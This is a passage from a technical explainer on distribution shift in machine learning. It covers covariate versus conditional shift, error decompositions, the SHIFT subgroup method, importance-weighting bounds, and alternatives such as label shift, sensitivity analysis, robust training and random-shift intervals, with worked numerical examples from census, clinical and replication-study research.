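| Share of target population | 10% | 30% | 60% | |
| Share of shared distribution | 27% | 47% | 27% | |
| Error under the training posterior | 10% | 20% | 30% | 15% in training, 20% on shared inputs |
| Error under the target posterior | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% on shared inputs, 40% in the target |

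The error rises by 25 points, from 15% to 40%. The first term is 5 points, because the shared distribution contains more old people than the training data and the model was always worse at predicting for them. The second term, which measures conditional shift, is 10 points. The third is also 10 points, because the target contains even more old people than the shared distribution.

Each term suggests a different response. If the first is large, reweighting the training data may be enough. If the second is large, the developer may need new labels from the target or an additional feature, such as education in the West Virginia example. If the third is large, the developer needs data on the kinds of people who were rare in training. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating them as similar in practice.

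The size of the second term also depends on the inputs used to measure it. In the example, conditional shift accounts for 10 of the 25 points when measured on the shared distribution, 5 on the training inputs, and 15 on the target inputs. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions changed little when they varied the shared distribution. One alternative, proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), gives the same three terms here. But a claim that conditional shift caused 40% of a drop has a definite meaning only if it specifies the inputs used.

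The second term measures a change in the model's error, not a change in the posterior. When spam among certain messages rises from 60% to 90%, a filter that blocks them makes fewer mistakes, so the term is negative. The term can also be zero because increases in error for some inputs cancel decreases for others. A term near zero therefore shows that it adds little to the model's average error, but it doesn't confirm the covariate shift assumption.

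### Changes that averages hide

Suppose a new posterior raises a model's error by 12 points for a quarter of patients and lowers it by 4 points for the rest. The average error is unchanged, so the decomposition shows no effect. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called SHIFT, which looks for subgroups that a change in the population has harmed.

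The user first chooses the smallest subgroup of concern, such as 5% of patients, and the largest acceptable rise in error. For conditional shift, SHIFT tests the hypothesis that no subgroup of at least that size has had a larger rise because of the new posterior. It uses half of the data to estimate the model's error at each input in both populations and mark the inputs where the rise seems too large. It then uses the other half to test whether the marked group's error rose by more than the limit. The test needs separate data because the worst-looking group in any dataset looks bad partly by chance. A similar test checks for subgroups harmed by covariate shift.

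In one simulation with ten features and 8,000 cases from each population, the posterior changed only where the first feature was extreme. SHIFT detected this violation in 56% of runs, while two standard kernel-based tests detected it in 26% and 6%.

If SHIFT finds a harmed subgroup, a second stage looks for the features responsible. It tests the hypothesis that a change involving only certain features explains the harm, and flags those features if the data fail to reject it. SHIFT rejects few hypotheses when the dataset is small, so it may flag many candidates. Singh and colleagues leave the final judgement to a human expert.

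Singh and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, trained on census data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. Covariate shift and conditional shift had each harmed some subgroup, and demographic features could explain both. They then updated the model only for the affected subgroup, using only those features. AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random covered person above a random uncovered one, was 69.2% originally, 73.0% after retraining for everyone and 74.8% after the targeted update. The uncertainty ranges of the last two overlap, so the targeted update may not be better overall.

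The other case was a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When it moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of the patients. In SHIFT's results, the number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues suspected that the two hospitals recorded this number differently, and found that the software had extracted it in different ways. After they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup.

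### Measuring conditional shift without overlap

Neither method can compare class probabilities at inputs that occur in only one population. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* proposes a measure that is still defined in this case. It pairs training inputs with nearby target inputs, then compares the label distributions within each pair.

The pairs come from optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. If the training inputs are piles of sand and the target inputs are holes, it fills the holes with the least carrying. A small extra term in the quantity being minimized makes the best plan unique. The average distance between paired inputs, including that term, measures covariate shift. The average difference between their label distributions measures conditional shift. Together with the training error and limits on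 how abruptly the model's output and the loss can change, these two numbers give an upper bound on the target error.

A positive value of the new measure doesn't show that the covariate shift assumption is false. Suppose the risk of a disease rises by one percentage point with each year of age, in the same way in both populations. Everyone in training is 50 and everyone in the target is 60. One risk curve fits both populations, which is compatible with the assumption. But the measure pairs people of 50 with people of 60, whose risks differ by 10 points, and gives a conditional shift of 0.1. The measure is still useful for bounding the error.

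Estimating conditional shift adds another upward bias when labels are noisy. The estimator compares individual labels because a dataset rarely contains many labels for the same input. If each of two labels has a 50% probability at every input in both populations, the true conditional shift is 0, but two randomly chosen labels differ half the time, so the estimate is 0.5. The bias disappears when the label is a fixed function of the features, and the paper shows that it is limited when the features predict the label well.

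One experiment used data from a contest in which entrants predicted the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. The training data came from 60 enzyme families, and each of the other 120 families was a separate target. The estimated bound followed the actual error closely, and the paper attributes the poor results of thousands of contestants to large conditional shift between families. This supports using the bound to predict error, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the poor results, because both biases can make covariate shift or ordinary noise look like conditional shift.

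### How often the posterior changes in tabular data

The largest count of conditional shifts comes from the study by Liu and colleagues that includes the California and Puerto Rico case. They applied the decomposition of Cai and colleagues to five datasets of census and traffic records. Each setting had one training population and several target populations. These are some of their results.

| Prediction | Training → target | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to conditional shift |
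|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger → older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

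Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that, across the whole collection, 80% of 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points are "primarily attributed" to conditional shift, but they don't define "primarily". Later they write that conditional shift accounts for over 50% of the drop in 87.2% of such pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The 80% figure would fit a cut-off between 50% and 60%.

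The number of pairs is also unclear. Liu and colleagues give 169 as both the total number of pairs they studied and the number with drops above 8 points, but the pair from 2010 and 2017 dropped only 6.4 points. The percentages 87.2% and 70.2% probably refer to a smaller set, because no whole number out of 169 gives either one. On any of these readings, conditional shift was the main cause of most large drops.

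The count behind the 80% figure includes only large drops, so it leaves out populations in which the model kept working. It therefore doesn't show that the posterior changes substantially in 80% of all uses of a model. The pairs also aren't independent, because many share a training population. Anything unusual about incomes in California, for example, can affect the comparison with every other state. Liu and colleagues also trained models on the largest demographic group in five popular datasets and tested them on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. These models did nearly as well as the best models for the smaller group, so the posterior seems to have changed little there, at least in ways that affect predictions.

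In the artificial age shift, Liu and colleagues drew 80% of the training data from younger Californians and 80% of the target data from older ones, with the dividing line at 25. Age was one of the features, so selection depended only on the features, which leaves the posterior unchanged. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, more than between California and Puerto Rico, and the decomposition correctly attributed none of the drop to conditional shift. A model can therefore fail badly even when the assumption holds. Liu and colleagues built the stable posterior into the design, so the result is weak evidence about how age groups differ naturally.

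They also compared 22 learning methods, each with many settings, to see whether the best in training were also the best in the target. Training accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy in the artificial age shift, but only 19% between California and Puerto Rico. Choosing the model with the highest training accuracy will therefore work much better in the age shift. But a larger share of conditional shift doesn't always make training accuracy less predictive. Training accuracy explained 51% of the variation for the taxi data, where conditional shift caused the whole drop, and only 4% for the accident data, where conditional shift caused 60% of it.

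In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found a different result on 15 other prediction tasks. Accuracy dropped more where the label frequencies had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The drop had no clear relation to their measures of covariate shift or conditional shift. In an exploratory analysis, they also found hints that covariate shift was behind most of the drop that label frequencies and training accuracy didn't explain.

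The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Label frequency can change while the posterior stays fixed, as in the survey, or when the posterior changes too, as in the spread of a disease, so we can't tell from the correlation which factor changed. Several of the 15 tasks also divide people by a characteristic such as disability status or body mass index. If that characteristic is one of the features, the two groups have no inputs in common, and nobody can check whether their posteriors agree. Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks with a significant drop, and they limit their conclusions to similar shifts. The choice of populations also matters, since their income model lost only 1.25 points between regions of the United States, while Liu and colleagues' lost 10.3 between California and Puerto Rico.

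### Evidence from repeated experiments

Social scientists face the same problem when they apply the result of an experiment to people elsewhere. They often adjust for recorded characteristics such as age, assuming that everything else has the same distribution in both places among people who share those characteristics. Researchers can check this assumption using replication projects, in which many groups repeat the same experiment, because the outcome is known at every site.

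Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 such studies, which tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They used data from some sites to predict the results at others, adjusted for covariates and calculated an interval for each prediction. A 95% interval should contain the result 95 times out of 100, but the adjusted intervals contained it too rarely. These intervals allow for chance and for differences in the recorded covariates, so the sites must also have differed in other ways.

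Jin and colleagues also used these data to measure covariate shift and conditional shift relative to how much the corresponding quantities vary between people. The results were more encouraging, as conditional shift was often no larger than covariate shift on this standardised scale.

The choice of scale can change which shift looks larger. Suppose people's test scores depend partly on recorded characteristics. The part of the score that these characteristics predict has a standard deviation of 2 points across people, and the remaining part has a standard deviation of 10. Between two sites, the average of the predicted part differs by 0.8 points (the covariate shift) and the average of the remaining part differs by 2 points (the conditional shift). The conditional shift is two and a half times as large as the covariate shift when both are measured in points, but half as large when they are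 measured in standard deviations (0.2 compared with 0.4).

The finding is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues. Recorded features often explain only a small part of how people differ, so conditional shift can cause most of a drop in accuracy even when it is smaller than covariate shift on the standardised scale.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which sites differ because of many small, unrelated influences. There is no reason to expect these influences to affect recorded characteristics less than unrecorded ones, so both should shift by similar amounts relative to their normal variation. A single large difference can break the pattern. For example, English proficiency differs greatly between California and Puerto Rico, and the data did not include it.

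Covariate shift can be measured without target labels, so this pattern could suggest how large the unseen conditional shift is. Some methods use the pattern to widen prediction intervals. But the covariate shift assumption still can't be tested from inputs alone, because researchers found the pattern at sites where they observed the outcomes, and anyone who relies on it elsewhere has to assume that the new site resembles those sites.

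Jin and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Lu and co-authors of welfare-to-work programmes, which help people on benefits find jobs. Differences in participants' recorded characteristics accounted for less than 10% of the differences between sites. Sites can also differ in their local job markets or in how staff run the programme, and reweighting participants cannot correct for those differences. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Kern and co-authors that was more favourable to covariate adjustment.

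Replication projects may understate such differences because their organisers ask every site to follow the same procedure. Measurement should therefore vary less between sites than between two hospitals that keep records differently. The 680 studies also test only 25 hypotheses, so the pattern may not hold for other questions.

### Images and text

There are no comparable counts for images and text. Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shifts to be rarer there unless the labels are very noisy, but they can't test this because their datasets are all tabular. The chest X-rays that different groups labelled differently are a counterexample, but they don't show how common such cases are.

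The methods are also harder to apply to images and text. Two photographs almost never have identical pixels, so analysts usually compare posteriors given a neural network's representation of the image. Singh and colleagues did this for text. They applied SHIFT to online comments that a network had turned into lists of 768 numbers, and detected drops in accuracy. But compressing the input can change the posterior, as it did for the satellite images that Cai and colleagues studied. A conditional shift measured this way may therefore come from the network's representation, even if people would label the original images or comments the same way in both populations.

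## What a violation costs, and weaker assumptions that can replace this one

Importance weights correct for a change in the inputs. If the class probabilities have changed too, even perfect weights give a wrong estimate of a model's error on the target population, but the estimate can be off by only a limited amount.

By the weighting identity, the weighted training error is the error the model would have on target inputs if their labels still followed the training posterior. Subtracting it from the true target error gives

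R_q(f) − E_p[w(x) · L(y, f(x))] = Σ q(x) · Σ [q(y|x) − p(y|x)] · L(y, f(x)),

where the outer sum runs over the inputs and the inner sum over the labels.

At each input, the label probabilities add up to 1 in both populations, so some labels gain exactly as much probability as others lose. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, the inner sum is largest when the loss is 1 for every label that gained probability and 0 for every label that lost some. It then equals the total gain, which statisticians call the total variation distance between the two posteriors:

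TV(x) = ½ · Σ |q(y|x) − p(y|x)|, summed over all labels y.

The ½ is there because the sum counts both gains and losses. With two labels, the distance is the change in the probability of either one. If three diagnoses have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in training and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the target, the distance is 0.1. The same reasoning applies when the inner sum is negative, so

|R_q(f) − E_p[w(x) · L(y, f(x))]| ≤ Σ q(x) · TV(x).

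The weighted error differs from the true target error by at most the average distance between the source and target posteriors over the target inputs. If that average is 0.1 and the weighted error is 15%, the true target error is between 5% and 25%. The posterior could have moved by 0.1 at every input, or by 0.5 for a fifth of the target cases and not at all for the rest, since both give an average of 0.1.

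More training data doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the derivation already assumes exact weights and an exact training posterior. The weighted estimate can also be off by the full limit. When the employment rate among 60-year-old women was 35% in training and 65% in the target, a model that predicted "no job" for all of them had an error rate exactly 30 points higher than the weighted estimate.

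### When weighting does harm

Suppose there are only two possible inputs, a and b, and the model is so simple that it must give both the same label.

| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training population | 90% | 10% |
| Share of target population | 10% | 90% |
| Importance weight | 1/9 | 9 |
| Probability of label 1 in training | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of label 1 in the target | 0.8 | 0.8 |

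Without weights, 73% of the training cases have label 1, so the model predicts 1 and is wrong on 20% of target cases. Weighting reduces the share with label 1 to 17%, so the model predicts 0 and is wrong on 80% of target cases. The weighted training error is only 17%, so the analyst expects the model to do well. The 63-point gap between 17% and 80% is the largest the bound allows, because the posterior moved by 0.7 for 90% of the target.

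The weights are correct, but they give nine times as much influence to the input whose training labels are out of date. The unweighted model does better only because those labels are rare in the training data. A more flexible model that could treat the inputs separately would not help. It would predict 1 at a and 0 at b, with or without weights, and be wrong on 74% of target cases.

### What the alternatives hold fixed

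Unlabelled target inputs are compatible with any target posterior, so an analyst who gives up the covariate shift assumption has to replace it.

| Approach | What it holds fixed | What it needs besides labelled training data | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The distribution of features within each label | Unlabelled target inputs | A disease changes its symptoms as well as its frequency |
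| Conditional probability shift | The distribution of the other features, given the label and a few named features | Unlabelled target inputs and the names of those few features | The analyst names the wrong features |
| Sparse joint shift | The same, but without naming the few features | Unlabelled target inputs and a limit on how many features may move | Too many features move |
| Sensitivity analysis | A limit on how far the posterior can move | Unlabelled target inputs and a choice of limit | The real change exceeds the limit |
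| Worst-case training | A set of distributions that contains the target | A choice of set | The set leaves out the target, or is so large that the model becomes too cautious |
| Random-shift intervals | The typical size of differences between populations | Results from earlier populations, or unlabelled target inputs | The new population differs in an unusual way |

Label shift is the simplest replacement. With two labels, it multiplies the odds of label 1 by the same factor at every input. This assumption is too rigid if a disease has become more common in one age group and rarer in another.

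### Different changes in different groups

The conditional probability shift model, from *A generalized approach to label shift*, lets the label frequencies change separately in each group. Let z stand for the features that define the groups, such as age, and v for the remaining features, such as symptoms. The model assumes that v has the same distribution in both populations once z and the label are known:

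q(v|y, z) = p(v|y, z).

Applying Bayes' rule within each group, as for label shift, gives the target posterior:

q(y|v, z) = p(y|v, z) · r(y, z) / Σ p(y′|v, z) · r(y′, z), summed over all labels y′,

where r(y, z) = q(y|z)/p(y|z) is the factor by which the label has become more or less common in that group.

In the paper's example, a disease affects 20% of people aged 40 or under and 40% of older people in the training population. In the target population, it affects 10% and 50%. If the two age groups are equally large, 30% of people are ill in both populations, so a label shift method would have nothing to correct. Under the formula, a patient whose symptoms gave a 50% probability of disease in training has a 60% probability in the target if they are over 40, and 31% otherwise.

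Calculating the factor r requires the target's disease rate in each group, which must be estimated from unlabelled data. Suppose the only symptom is a test result, which at any age is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. If 50% of older people in the target test positive, half of them must be ill, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. With richer features, the paper uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm. This calculates each target patient's probability of being ill from the current disease rates, fits new rates to those probabilities, and repeats. A regression links the rates to z, so z can also be a number such as exact age.

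The method fails if the symptoms change. Suppose half of the older people in the target are ill, but a milder strain means the test detects only 70% of cases. The share of positive tests is then 40%, which gives an estimated disease rate of 37.5%. This estimate is a slight fall from 40%, when the true rate has risen to 50%.

The analyst also has to know which features to put in z. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, drop this requirement. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but the other features have the same distribution as before among customers with the same state and outcome. They call this a sparse joint shift, meaning that the label and at most m unspecified features change together.

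Their method, SEES, reweights the training data to make its inputs resemble the target inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and at most m features. The features it selects also help explain the shift. On datasets with natural shifts, SEES reduced the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

The limit m is essential because two rival explanations of the same target inputs might each involve a different set of m features. With ten features and m = 3, at least four features keep their distribution under both explanations and can be used to rule one out. With m = 6, the two sets might cover every feature, leaving none to distinguish the explanations. Chen and colleagues prove that leftover features identify the shift only if their distributions differ enough between labels, so a feature unrelated to the label, such as the colour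 of a customer's file, would not help.

### A limit on how far the posterior moves

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a limit on how much the posterior could have changed between source and target, then calculates the range of conclusions that limit allows. This doesn't require estimating the target posterior. The total variation bound is a simple case. If the average distance between the source and target posteriors is at most 0.1, the target error is within 10 percentage points of the weighted estimate.

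Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, apply this approach to clinical trials. The trial provides outcomes for treated and untreated patients, while the target population provides only features. Within each treatment group, they assume that

1/Λ ≤ q(y|x)/p(y|x) ≤ Λ

for every outcome y. With Λ = 1, this is the covariate shift assumption. With Λ = 2, any outcome can be up to twice as common in the target, or as little as half as common, among patients with the same features.

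Suppose all patients have the same recorded features, and 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover in the trial, so the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 points. With Λ = 1.1, the effect in the target could be anywhere from 12 to 27 points. With Λ = 1.25, it could be zero, because the share of treated patients who don't recover and the share of untreated patients who do could both rise from 40% to 50%. Asiaee and colleagues call this value of Λ the tipping point. A reader who thinks a relative change of 25% is implausible can still trust that the treatment helps in the target.

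If the outcome is a number such as blood pressure, the highest possible average comes from giving the largest outcomes a weight of Λ and the rest a weight of 1/Λ. The weights have to average 1, so with Λ = 2 the top third of outcomes count double and the other two thirds count half. Finding this worst case only requires sorting the outcomes.

In one simulation with a hidden change in the patients, the range for Λ = 1.4 contained the true effect in 98% of 1,000 runs and was 1.36 units wide on average. The range for Λ = 2 always contained it but was twice as wide. An ordinary confidence interval, which assumes the posterior is fixed, was only 0.80 units wide and contained the true effect about 70% of the time. Larger trials made that interval less likely to contain the true effect, because it narrowed around the wrong value.

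The data don't determine the right Λ. Asiaee and colleagues suggest comparing the outcomes of groups that the trial recorded, such as younger and older patients, to estimate roughly how much an unrecorded difference might matter. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* limits the change in the average answer instead, and proposes using the size of the covariate shift as a guide to the largest plausible change. That guide comes from the replication studies, so it applies only on their standardised scale and to populations that resemble their sites.

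Researchers also disagree about what to limit. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) restricts the average change across outcomes because a limit on every outcome can be too cautious. Asiaee and colleagues object that limiting only the average allows enormous changes in rare outcomes, which can make the range wider. Either approach can be better, depending on the shift. If one rare side effect becomes three times as common and little else changes, the limit on every outcome, Λ, has to be 3, which also allows common outcomes to become three times as common. The average change is small, so a limit on the average is more informative.

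Allowing for larger shifts doesn't help if the analysis assumes the wrong kind of shift. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) constructs prediction intervals that allow for a range of label shifts. It notes that a larger range widens the intervals but cannot correct for a violation of the label shift assumption.

### Training for the worst case

Worst-case training, also called distributionally robust optimization, builds the possible changes into the training of the model. The analyst chooses a set U of distributions near the training distribution, then looks for the model whose highest error on any of them is as low as possible:

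minimise over f the maximum of R_q(f) over all q in U.

One common version minimises the average loss on the hardest cases in the training data, such as the hardest 10%.

Some versions keep the covariate shift assumption and protect only against a lack of training data in parts of the target. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, describe training as a game against an opponent who chooses the label probabilities at the target inputs. The opponent can choose any probabilities that agree with certain averages in the training data. With log loss, the best model in the basic version of this game has the form

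P(y|x) ∝ exp([p(x)/q(x)] · θ · φ(x, y)),

where φ contains the properties that have to match and θ contains the fitted parameters.

The ratio in this formula is the reciprocal of the importance weight. Suppose there are two labels and the evidence θ · φ favours label 1 by 2. If the input is equally common in both populations, the model gives label 1 a probability of 88%. If the input is ten times rarer in training than in the target, the probability is only 55%. The model's predictions therefore become less certain where importance weighting would rely heavily on a few training examples.

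Liu and Ziebart point out that with many features, such a model's predictions can be uncertain almost everywhere, and they propose compromises between it and importance weighting. In one simulated example, the model's loss on the target fell as it extrapolated further, but rose again when it extrapolated as far as importance weighting does.

Results on real tabular data are disappointing. Liu and colleagues, whose study included the California and Puerto Rico case, tested 22 methods, including five versions of worst-case training. The five versions did well in three of the seven main comparisons, including the artificial age shift, and poorly in the others, and their accuracy depended heavily on their settings. Methods designed to balance groups or make predictions fairer did not clearly improve on XGBoost, the ordinary tree-based method they were built on. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time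 Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise describes robust training as ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to worst-case training. Liu and colleagues applied it to neural networks, while many of the strongest competitors used decision trees, so some of the difference may come from the type of model. The trees were more accurate on the target population than other methods in most comparisons, but their accuracy fell about as much from training to target, so they may just have fitted the training population better.

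Gardner and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that improving accuracy on the training population is likely to improve accuracy under shift. Relying on this is reasonable when the posterior is fairly stable, but not in a case like Puerto Rico, where training accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly.

Worst-case training improved noticeably when Liu and colleagues chose its settings using labelled target data. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in choosing the set U. Without information about the target, the training may protect the model against changes other than the one that occurs.

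### Treating the change as random

Several recent methods treat any shift that reweighting doesn't correct as a random draw. They make intervals wide enough to allow for a shift of the usual size, without predicting its direction.

Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, estimate this size from past mistakes. Suppose a company has used reweighting to estimate a rate in many earlier regions and has later measured the true rate in each. Let ρ be the average mistake, and let γ² be the variance of the mistakes beyond what sampling noise explains. If the estimate for a new region is t with standard error σ, the 95% interval is

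t − ρ ± 1.96 · √(σ² + γ²).

For example, suppose the past estimates were 1 percentage point too high on average. The mistakes had a standard deviation of 3 points, and sampling noise alone would have given 1 point, so γ² = 9 − 1 = 8. In a new region, the estimate is 40% with a standard error of 1 point. The usual interval is 38% to 42%, but the adjusted one is about 33% to 45%.

The method needs only the past estimates and their standard errors, so a company that has deleted its individual records can still use it. When there are few past regions, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues repeatedly resample them to allow for uncertainty about ρ and γ². The intervals are reliable on average over regions like those in the past, but they offer no guarantee for a particular region.

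Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, deal with the harder case in which there are no past results. They assume that, besides any systematic change in some features, many small influences make particular combinations of features and outcome slightly more or less common in the target. If there is no systematic change, the difference between the two samples' averages of any quantity f has variance

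(1/n_p + 1/n_q + δ²) · Var(f),

where n_p and n_q are the sample sizes and δ² is the strength of the random change. The same δ² applies to features and outcomes, so an analyst can estimate it from the features alone.

Suppose each sample has 10,000 people and each feature has a standard deviation of 1. Sampling noise gives the differences between feature averages a variance of 0.0002. If the differences are typically about 0.05, their variance is about 0.0025, and subtracting the sampling noise gives a δ² of about 0.0023. The average outcome in the training sample is only as informative about the target average as 417 labelled target cases would be. Even with unlimited training data, it would be no more informative than about 435 labelled target cases, because 1/δ² is about 435.

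If some of the differences between feature distributions are random, importance weights that correct all of them add noise, so Jin and Rothenhäusler use weights only for features whose differences look systematic. For the rest, they combine information from both samples. *Nonparametric Regression for Random Unbiased Perturbations* (2025) similarly finds that random shifts act as extra variance in curve fitting, so the best model becomes simpler as the shifts grow.

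Jin and Rothenhäusler tested their approach on three collections of data with known outcomes at every site. In a replication project across 25 laboratories, where large systematic differences were unlikely, their estimates had up to 40% less error than a standard weighted estimate, and their intervals were reliable. In a second collection, whose organisers had deliberately chosen different kinds of participants, the intervals contained the result at least as often as they should.

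The third collection contained incomes in different US states. The new intervals were much better than those based on covariate shift alone, but they still contained the true value too rarely for several states, including California and New York. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that the changes relevant to income may be larger than the changes in the recorded features. A single δ² can't account for that difference, which can't be detected from the features.

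### Target labels and better features

Labelled target cases make many of these assumptions unnecessary. If an analyst labels 250 randomly chosen target cases and the model is wrong on 20% of them, its true error rate is probably between 15% and 25%, regardless of how the posterior has changed. Choosing between two models can take fewer labels. In the example where weighting did harm, 20 labelled target cases would identify the better model more than 99% of the time.

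Target labels can also improve the model. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to their Californian training data. This helped more when the cases came from the group where the two places' income models disagreed most. Finding that group also required labelled data from Puerto Rico, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 labels are enough to both find the group and correct the model. An analyst who labels only the most affected group also needs a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

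Researchers can also use a small target sample to choose between models and settings. In the Puerto Rico comparison, this substantially improved both worst-case training and tree-based methods, while three ways of choosing with Californian data alone gave results similar to one another. Liu and colleagues conclude that even a small target dataset can be worth having for this.

The other practical remedy is to record a feature that makes the posterior more stable. Among the 60-year-old women, the total variation distance was 0.3 when the model used only age and sex. Adding education reduced it to zero. Such a feature has to be available for both populations, and adding it can reduce the overlap between their input distributions.

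A new feature may also work for only one target. Recording proficiency in English helped in Puerto Rico but not in South Dakota. A developer who serves both places would therefore need some labels from each to find out whether a new feature has worked. Liu and colleagues warn that collecting more data about the people a model serves worst may raise privacy concerns for marginalised groups.
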